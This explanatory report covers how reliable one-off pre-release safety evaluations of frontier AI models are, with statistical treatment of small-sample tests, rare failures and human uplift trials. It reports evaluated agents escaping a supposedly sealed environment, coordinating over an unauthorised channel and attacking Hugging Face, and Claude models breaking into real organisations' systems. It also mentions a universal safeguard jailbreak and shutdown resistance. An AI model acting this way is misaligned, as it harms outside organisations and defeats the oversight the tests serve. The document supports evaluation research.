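# The reliability of one-off safety evaluations before an AI model's release

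## What makes a safety evaluation before release a one-off?

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is one or more tests of whether the model could help someone do serious harm, whether it behaves as its makers intend, and whether its protections work. The companies that build the most advanced models run these evaluations before release and let outsiders run some of them. The results help the companies decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

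Much of the safety testing before a model's release happens only once. An evaluator (the person, team or organisation that designs, runs, grades or interprets a test) gets a few days with an unfinished model, writes up the results, and may never see that version again. A one-off evaluation is a safety test that an evaluator runs once and cannot repeat under the same conditions within the time, money or access available.

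The models in question are frontier models, roughly those that match or beat the best existing general-purpose systems. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used a similar definition, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which systems would qualify. The institute admitted that this could miss other risky systems.

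### Who tests, and for what

Developers test their own models. Government institutes also test some of them, chiefly UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credits both with improving the security of its systems. Outside organisations test models too, and there are a few dozen of these worldwide, by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. No law requires developers to give any of them access, though Anthropic has recently arranged employee-like access for assessors from one outside firm.

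Most of the effort goes into three things: dangerous capability, behaviour and safeguards.

A capability test measures what the model can do, alone or in the hands of someone with bad intentions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, describes three common designs. An evaluator can compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe enough, or test one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. In the most ambitious design, novices attempt a long simulated stretch of an attack with and without the model. The results are compared with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI, for example, counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without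 human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

Behaviour tests check whether the model lies, cheats, or oversteps its instructions when it has a choice. The results are hard to interpret because a clean record covers only the situations that somebody thought to set up. OpenAI added a caution to this effect to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it.

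In safeguard tests, testers try to get past a model's protections, which are the refusals it learned in training and the filters that block dangerous requests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026, OpenAI tested it against the tricks that had beaten earlier safeguards and against new ones.

A scaffold (or harness) is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, by rewording prompts, adding tools, training it further, or working around its refusals. Capability testers often ask the developer to switch the filters off, since a refusal reveals little about ability, so the system they test differs from the one the public gets.

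### Why there is no second attempt

Time is the most obvious constraint. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent assessment often needs at least 20. UK AISI's 2024 plan allowed several weeks for its deepest tier of testing, so four days would be too short to run that tier even once. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, adds that testers often share a single connection to the model and can reach its usage cap before their time runs out.

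Evaluators can also run out of money. Axios reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model was tested.

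Some tests measure people as well as models. An uplift study gives the same task to people with and without access to the model and compares their results to measure uplift, the improvement that access brings. Someone who has spent weeks mastering a laboratory procedure will already know it when the next model arrives, so repeating the study requires new people, who will differ from the first group in skill and motivation. UK AISI concluded in 2024 that studies with people take too much time and care to cover every dangerous subject.

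The model may also change during or after the evaluation. In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and within six hours of expert work found a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that its own external testing had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. UK AISI's result therefore describes a system that OpenAI did not release, and the evidence that the released safeguards work is OpenAI's own statement. Smaller changes are routine. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a period in which OpenAI supplied several successive versions of the model, which it released to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio reported scores for the version that OpenAI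 described as representative of the launch.

A test can also do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment it believed was sealed off from the open internet. The agents under test (models that take actions over many steps, using tools) escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

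The agents were supposed to work separately but pooled their efforts, so the outcome can't be treated as a count of independent attempts. Outsiders also can't rerun the test, because the model that led the attack was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers.

The same incident spoiled some test material, because a test question works only while the model has not seen the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) discloses that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public data set. Developers may never train a model on that data, but an evaluator who uses those tasks next year will have to rule it out, and a high score will be open to doubt in a way that it was not before. Responsible disclosure of software flaws can also spoil tasks.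 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests cyber capability, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is disclosing to the parties concerned. Once the details become public, a later model may have been trained on descriptions of the flaws that Astra had to discover.

After OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs (a run is one attempt by a model at one task) for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the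 day the review began. Internal testing resumed fairly soon, but external testing of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", as Anthropic put it in the Reuters account.

### How final the loss is

The word "one-off" covers cases that differ a good deal in how much an evaluator could still recover.

Some safety evaluations are one-offs because nobody repeated them, though repeating them was possible. In expert red-teaming, where specialists spend hours trying to draw dangerous help out of a model, UK AISI noted that testers usually try each scenario only once because the work takes so much human effort. In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, three biologists spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two versions of the model. In the same eight-day window, SecureBio ran its automated 322-question virology test on the newer version at least ten times.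 Only the virology score therefore comes with any evidence of how much it would vary if the test were repeated. Given the budget, another three biologists could have supplied such evidence for the conversations.

Other tests can be run again, but only under changed conditions. Anthropic's external cyber evaluations have resumed, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the new rules. Evaluators should now check beforehand that each task has a solution, state in the prompt what is off limits, and have a monitor end any run that breaks those limits. This makes the test different from the one run in June, because a model that once scored by going out of bounds will now have its run ended. Matching results would give some reassurance about both tests, but if the results differ, the cause could be the model or the rules, and the scores alone won't be enough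 to tell which. An uplift study repeated with new participants has the same weakness, as does an attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards in their released form.

Other tests can't be repeated at all. A participant can encounter a task for the first time only once, and private questions can't be made private again after they become public. The July evaluation also can't be repeated as long as OpenAI withholds its research prototype, and few people would want to recreate the other conditions, which included a real company being affected by the test.

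Whether an evaluation is a one-off also depends on the deadline. A test that can be repeated is still a one-off if there is no time to repeat it before the release decision. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after the limited release and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts while answering 99% of safe ones. These results were useful, but they came too late to inform the decision on the limited release.

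### What a second attempt would reveal

Repeating a safety evaluation would solve only part of the problem. It can average out random variation in the results, but it can't correct a flaw in the test itself, just as weighing yourself many times on a miscalibrated bathroom scale won't give your true weight.

Suppose a person weighs exactly 70 kilos. One scale wavers: four readings in a row come out at 71.1, 69.2, 70.4 and 69.5. Another scale shows 68.0 every time. The wavering scale suffers from random error, which changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next. The low scale suffers from bias, an error that pushes every measurement in the same direction. In symbols, each reading is

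reading = true weight + bias + random error

Averaging several readings reduces only the last term, the random error. If the random errors are independent, their typical size in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so a typical random error of 1 kilo falls to 0.2 kilos after 25 readings. Averaging does not reduce the bias. A thousand readings on the low scale average 68.0, and an owner who trusts them becomes more confident in a weight that is still wrong by the same amount.

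Reliability is how far a result would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement, and the low scale is highly reliable. Validity is how far a result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, and the low scale's readings are not valid for deciding whether a person is under a 69-kilo limit. The owner can identify the wavering scale within a minute by taking repeated readings, but needs an outside check, such as a known weight or a scale of a different make, to catch the low one. A person who gets only one reading of 68 cannot tell which fault the scale has, or whether it has one at all.

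Validity also depends on the question. A scale that reads low can still show that someone has lost three kilos since March, because the bias is the same on both dates and cancels out. The Frontier Model Forum's comparisons between a new model and an older one benefit in the same way, provided that the evaluator put the same effort into elicitation for both. The bias does matter when checking a model against a capability threshold, as it would when checking a person against a weight limit. If evaluators don't know how to elicit a model's full capabilities, every run will underestimate them, and a dangerous model can pass even when the runs agree. In 2024, UK AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit anything near what a determined attacker might.

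OpenAI switched off its content filters for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how accurately the model would refuse once deployed. Repeating the assessment with the filters off would not have settled the question.

Anthropic's summer incidents are harder to classify. In its assessment of them, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) this severe. More runs of the same audit might have caught the behaviour if it was merely rare, but not if nothing in the audit was likely to provoke it. Anthropic has since added new kinds of test, including a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution, which suggests that it at least partly blames the choice of scenarios. But the break-ins occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, roughly one in 23,500, so rarity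 may well have contributed too.

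## How much can a small number of test runs show?

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs for break-ins. Most safety tests before release have far fewer runs, and a long, expensive test may have only ten. The result of ten runs depends partly on the model and partly on luck, and fairly simple arithmetic shows how much could be luck.

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, on a simulated corporate network it had built called The Last Ones. To finish, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had finished. UK AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which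 finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only 10 attempts for each version, these results are not enough to conclude that the model had become twice as good.

### Three in ten and six in ten

Suppose that a checkpoint has some fixed chance *p* of finishing the attack in any one run, and that the runs don't influence each other. The share of successful runs will then scatter around *p* from one batch of ten to the next. The typical size of that scatter is the standard error of a proportion:

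standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error of an observed success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the true success rate and *n* is the number of runs. Evaluators don't know *p*, so they substitute the rate they observed. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14.5 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

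Evaluators often turn the standard error into a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. They usually take 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share, which for 3 successes in 10 gives 2% to 58%. This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. It can fail with only ten results. One success in ten gives an interval from −9% to 29%, but a success rate can't be negative. No successes in ten gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if ten failures had proved that the model could never succeed.

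*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is tolerable for most purposes, but it grows as the sample shrinks.

An exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, does not use the bell curve. It includes every true success rate at which the observed count would not be too unlikely. For the first Mythos checkpoint, which succeeded in three of ten runs, the exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 6.7%, three or more successes would occur in only 2.5% of batches of ten, and at 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

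A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*. If one accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the middle 95% of that distribution.

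| Runs finished | Normal approximation | Exact interval | Bayesian interval, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |

Exact intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level requires, and usually more often, so they tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is approximate. The choice hardly matters for a release decision here, because every interval in the table is very wide under any reputable method.

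The two checkpoints' intervals overlap a great deal, but the difference between the checkpoints needs its own test, such as Fisher's exact test. The twenty runs produced nine successes. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide those nine at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Luck could therefore easily explain the apparent doubling.

UK AISI is probably right that the newer checkpoint is stronger, and the p-value above is not evidence that the two are equal. With the same flat prior as before, the probability that the newer one has the higher true rate is about 90%. It also finished UK AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never finished it. The data don't show how much stronger the newer one is, so "twice as good" is a guess.

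A comparison needs about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a true difference between rates of 30% and 60%. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a price of roughly $85 per full-length run for two earlier Claude models, so 40 runs of one checkpoint would cost about $3,400 at that price. For a government institute, time and access seem to be tighter limits than money.

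### Ten runs of one network

All ten runs attacked the same network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a single task, with its 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A model has to chain the steps together, so if it gets stuck early, the run doesn't test its ability on the later steps. Ten runs therefore don't provide 320 separate measurements of skill. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed very little about its ability to attack that equipment.

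*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the effect of which questions were chosen for the test from the effect of how the model happened to answer them, both of which are partly luck.

variance of average score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / number of questions

Running every question *K* times divides the variance within questions by *K* but leaves the variance between questions unchanged. Together these make up the total variance, which is the square of the standard error. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because they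 don't reduce the variance between questions.

Repeating a test on one network doesn't average out the differences between networks. A thousand runs on The Last Ones, a simulated network, would show very precisely how often Mythos Preview beats it, but not how the model would do on another network. UK AISI has so few simulated networks that it treats comparisons on them as weaker evidence than comparisons on its 70 narrow cyber tasks.

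A large set of tasks can have a milder form of the same problem. Tasks often come in families, such as several questions about one text or several exploits of one kind of flaw, and a model that solves one member of a family will probably solve the others. If each family has *m* tasks, and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the effective sample size is

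effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Fifty tasks in ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, give about as much information as 17 independent tasks. An evaluator who enters 50 into the standard-error formula will report an error bar that is much too short.

Miller measured the effect of related questions using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the naive standard error was 0.44 points, while a clustered standard error, which accounts for questions sharing a passage, was 1.34. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the questions carried about as much information as one ninth as many independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering increased the standard error by only about 10%, so an evaluator has to compute the correction for each test rather than apply a standard one.

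The correction is unreliable when there are few families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gave each family its own success rate produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. The mathematics is not new, but evaluators have been slow to adopt it, which *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for these calculations, attributes to the lack of a standard tool that fits the way they store their results.

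### When nothing goes wrong

In a test of behaviour or safeguards, the hoped-for result is zero failures. A clean record has a simple upper bound. If a model fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, then the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

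The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26%. A hundred clean runs rule out rates above 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%. (The table's exact interval for 0 of 10 reaches 31% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end.)

The same bound applies when a model never succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in UK AISI's April results, made ten full-length attempts at The Last Ones and never finished. Its true completion rate could still be as high as 26%, while the first Mythos checkpoint's could be as low as 7%, so the completions alone don't firmly establish which model is better. Mythos averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which is some further evidence that Mythos was better.

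A perfect score has the same weakness. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in its narrow suite that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. Even if those six were a random sample of all such tasks, the model could still fail on up to 39% of the rest. Repeating the six tasks wouldn't lower that figure, because the uncertainty is about tasks outside the suite.

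Even a low failure rate can produce many failures once a model is released and widely used. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a 3% failure rate, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million uses. Even a rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand failures in every billion uses. An evaluator would need three million clean runs to rule out a rate that low at 95% confidence.

If Anthropic's break-ins had occurred independently, at their overall rate of one in 23,500 runs, an audit of 10,000 runs would have had a 65% chance of including none. An audit without the misconfiguration behind them would have been even more likely to miss them.

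### Failure rates too low to test for

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Civil aviation usually aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a program meets this target takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

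Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that, given a flat prior on the failure probability, a system that has completed *n* runs without failure has a (n + 1)/(2n + 1) chance of completing the next *n* without failure, which is barely above one half when *n* is large. Being confident about a period a thousand times longer than the test would require strong evidence from another source.

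Butler and Finelli examined "reliability growth" models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extend the trend, and found that they still need excessive amounts of testing. Another approach is redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system fails only if enough of the versions fail together. If each version fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only once in 100 million uses. But confirming independence at such low rates would take the same impossible amount of testing, and separate programmers may well make mistakes on the same hard case.

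The objection about redundancy applies to AI safeguards. Suppose that a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in a thousand, and that a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in a thousand. Multiplying these rates to get a combined failure rate of one in a million assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. A strange phrasing that gets past the model's training could easily get past the filter too, in which case the combined rate would be close to one in a thousand.

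Testing is still useful, because the argument is about extreme reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The amount of testing needed depends on how much failure is tolerable. If one bad answer in a thousand is acceptable, about 3,000 independent runs without a failure are enough, and an automated test can manage that. If a single failure could help someone kill thousands of people, no test that fits into a few weeks before release can give enough assurance.

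### Asking the same question a hundred times

Testers can easily get more runs by giving a model the same prompt repeatedly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it the next time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a shallow test with a deep one, using about 90 prompts that covered 18 categories of risk and came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. Four models responded to each prompt three times in the shallow test and 100 times in the deep one, both at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness.

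In the shallow test, all four models scored well, between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. In the deep test, every model had some failures and fewer prompts with none. Part of that drop is inevitable, because a deeper test will mark more prompts as unsafe even if the model hasn't changed. A prompt that draws a bad answer 2% of the time will pass all of three attempts 94% of the time, but all of 100 attempts only 13% of the time. The main benefit of the extra runs is a finer estimate of how often each prompt fails, since three attempts can only give a failure rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

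Broadwater converted the failure rates into expected incidents per 100,000 uses. If only harmful answers count as failures, Google's small Gemma 3N model would produce 5,361 incidents and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would produce 1,262, a ratio of about four to one. If failures to refuse also count, the ratio rises to eleven to one. If gibberish counts too, the ratio falls to two and a half to one, because GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in about 6% of its answers. The definition of failure changed the ratio by a larger factor than most sampling errors would with this many test runs.

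These models are older and mostly small, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems that developers release in late 2026. The incident counts also depend on the assumptions that future users will send prompts like these 90 and that the answers are independent, which Broadwater presents only as a working approximation. He found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Miller's arithmetic implies that an evaluator who has reached that point should spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same design and calibration figures, so it doesn't count as an independent replication. It gives failure rates for Gemma 3N of 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one.

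### Forecasting failures that the test never saw

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated sampling to try to predict from a few hundred prompts what will happen over tens of thousands. A prompt that produced no bad answer in testing still has some probability of producing one, called its elicitation probability. Two prompts can look equally safe after a single try even if one has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a bad answer and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

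Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, so the method concentrates on them. The evaluator measures the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test and converts it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. The evaluator then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fits a straight line, and extends it to the larger number of prompts expected after release.

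Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting dangerous instructions, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from −13.8 to −9.2. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold increase in prompts also multiplies the logarithm by two thirds. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then elicit dangerous instructions about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test that tried each of a thousand prompts once would almost certainly have elicited none.

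The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. They also assume that the test results extend far enough into the tail for this pattern to appear, and that users will send the same kinds of prompts after release as the test contained. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual prompt can skew the forecast.

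The team tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, which suggests that some of the other forecasts were much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

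Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, but real harm could come in many other wordings. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, which takes much more computation. The average error there was a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). Forecasts of misaligned choices, such as resisting a shutdown, also beat the simpler method, but they came from artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it can use real tools.

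A forecast within a factor of ten is far more useful than a report that a behaviour never appeared in testing. From the forecast, a developer could learn that the behaviour will probably appear within weeks of release. However, the experiments tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while a popular model handles billions of queries a day. Nobody has checked whether the straight-line trend holds that far out. Jones and colleagues also left changes in the kind of query for later work. The forecast therefore doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, because those prompts are no longer of the kind the evaluator sampled.

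## What have the costliest one-off tests, trials with human participants, shown?

Safety tests that measure people yield far less data per dollar than tests that measure only a model. UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 a run. According to METR, the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance so far cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, or about $12,400 each. Each participant provided one yes-or-no result on the trial's main question.

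Researchers run trials with human participants because a model's test scores don't show what a person could do with its help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether access to it would let a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers of an uplift trial randomly assign participants either to use the model or to join a control group without it. The control group usually keeps ordinary internet access, because the trial is meant to measure how much the model adds to what people can already look up. If participants chose their own group, those who chose the model might be more able, and the effect of their ability could be mistaken for an effect of the model. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance,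 and these differences shrink as the groups grow.

Before the trial starts, the organisers name a primary outcome, the one result they will use to judge whether the model helped. They choose it in advance because chance will produce an impressive difference somewhere if they compare enough results. If a model gives no help, a team that runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

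The organisers also have to recruit enough people to give the trial adequate statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. An effect normally counts as detected if the p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. Power depends on the size of the effect, the number of participants and the base rate, which is how often the control group succeeds. The organisers can only guess the base rate in advance.

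### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the $1.9 million trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and others. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

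Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that imitated the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to ask for. The scientists who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

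In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the primary outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

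Most experts had predicted a different result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters who had not seen the results to predict them. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to double the rate.

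### What a low base rate does to power

The planners had made a similar mistake. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so the trial lost most of that power.

Expressing the effect as an odds ratio helps explain why. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so the internet group's 5 finishers and 71 non-finishers give odds of 0.070. If AI access truly doubled the odds, to 0.141, the success rate would be 12.3%, or 5.8 percentage points above the internet group's rate.

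Now compare those 5.8 points with the noise. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂,

standard error of the difference = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which comes to about 4.7 points here. The trial used a one-sided test, meaning that it looked only for an improvement, and such a test needs a difference of about 1.645 standard errors, or 7.7 points. The true difference is smaller than that, so the trial would find it only with some help from luck. This rough calculation gives a power of about 34%, and Hong and colleagues put it at about 36%.

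| | Planners' assumption | Observed base rate, odds doubled | Observed base rate, odds tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with internet alone | 18.8% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI | 40.4% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| Difference | 21.6 points | 5.8 points | 10.9 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 7.2 points | 4.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Power | 90% | 36% | 73% |

The planners' assumption corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.9, so the first and last columns show nearly the same effect at different base rates. The lower base rate halves the difference but reduces the standard error by only about a quarter, so power falls from 90% to 73%.

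The real trial needed an even larger difference to reach significance than the table suggests, because it used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter with small counts. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13. A trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at this base rate.

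Few people finished all three core tasks because two of them proved much harder than expected. The planners had predicted that 53% of internet users would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus, but the actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate as the product of these three probabilities. That is roughly right, but multiplying the observed rates predicts only about one finisher among 76 people. There were five because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and because nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing cells. Two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site concedes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result with numbers this small.

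The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI access had no effect. Even if access had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this one would have found no significant difference almost two times out of three.

Still, four successes in 77 are hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%, so the planners' 40% and the forecasters' 27% were both far too high. The trial also rules out a gain of 15 or 20 percentage points. It doesn't rule out a doubling from a very low base, which would be a large relative increase but a small absolute one. Which of these matters more depends on how many people might try. Six extra successes per hundred attempts is modest if five people in the world are trying, but alarming if five thousand are.

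### Pooling the five tasks

Nine finishers provide very little data, so Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once, which uses five results from each participant instead of one. The model gives every task its own difficulty and every participant a level of skill, and it assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks differ but resemble one another. Results from the other tasks therefore help estimate the effect of AI on a task with few successes. If AI users did better at growing cells, the estimated effect of AI on producing a virus also shifts towards a benefit, unless the virus results strongly contradict it.

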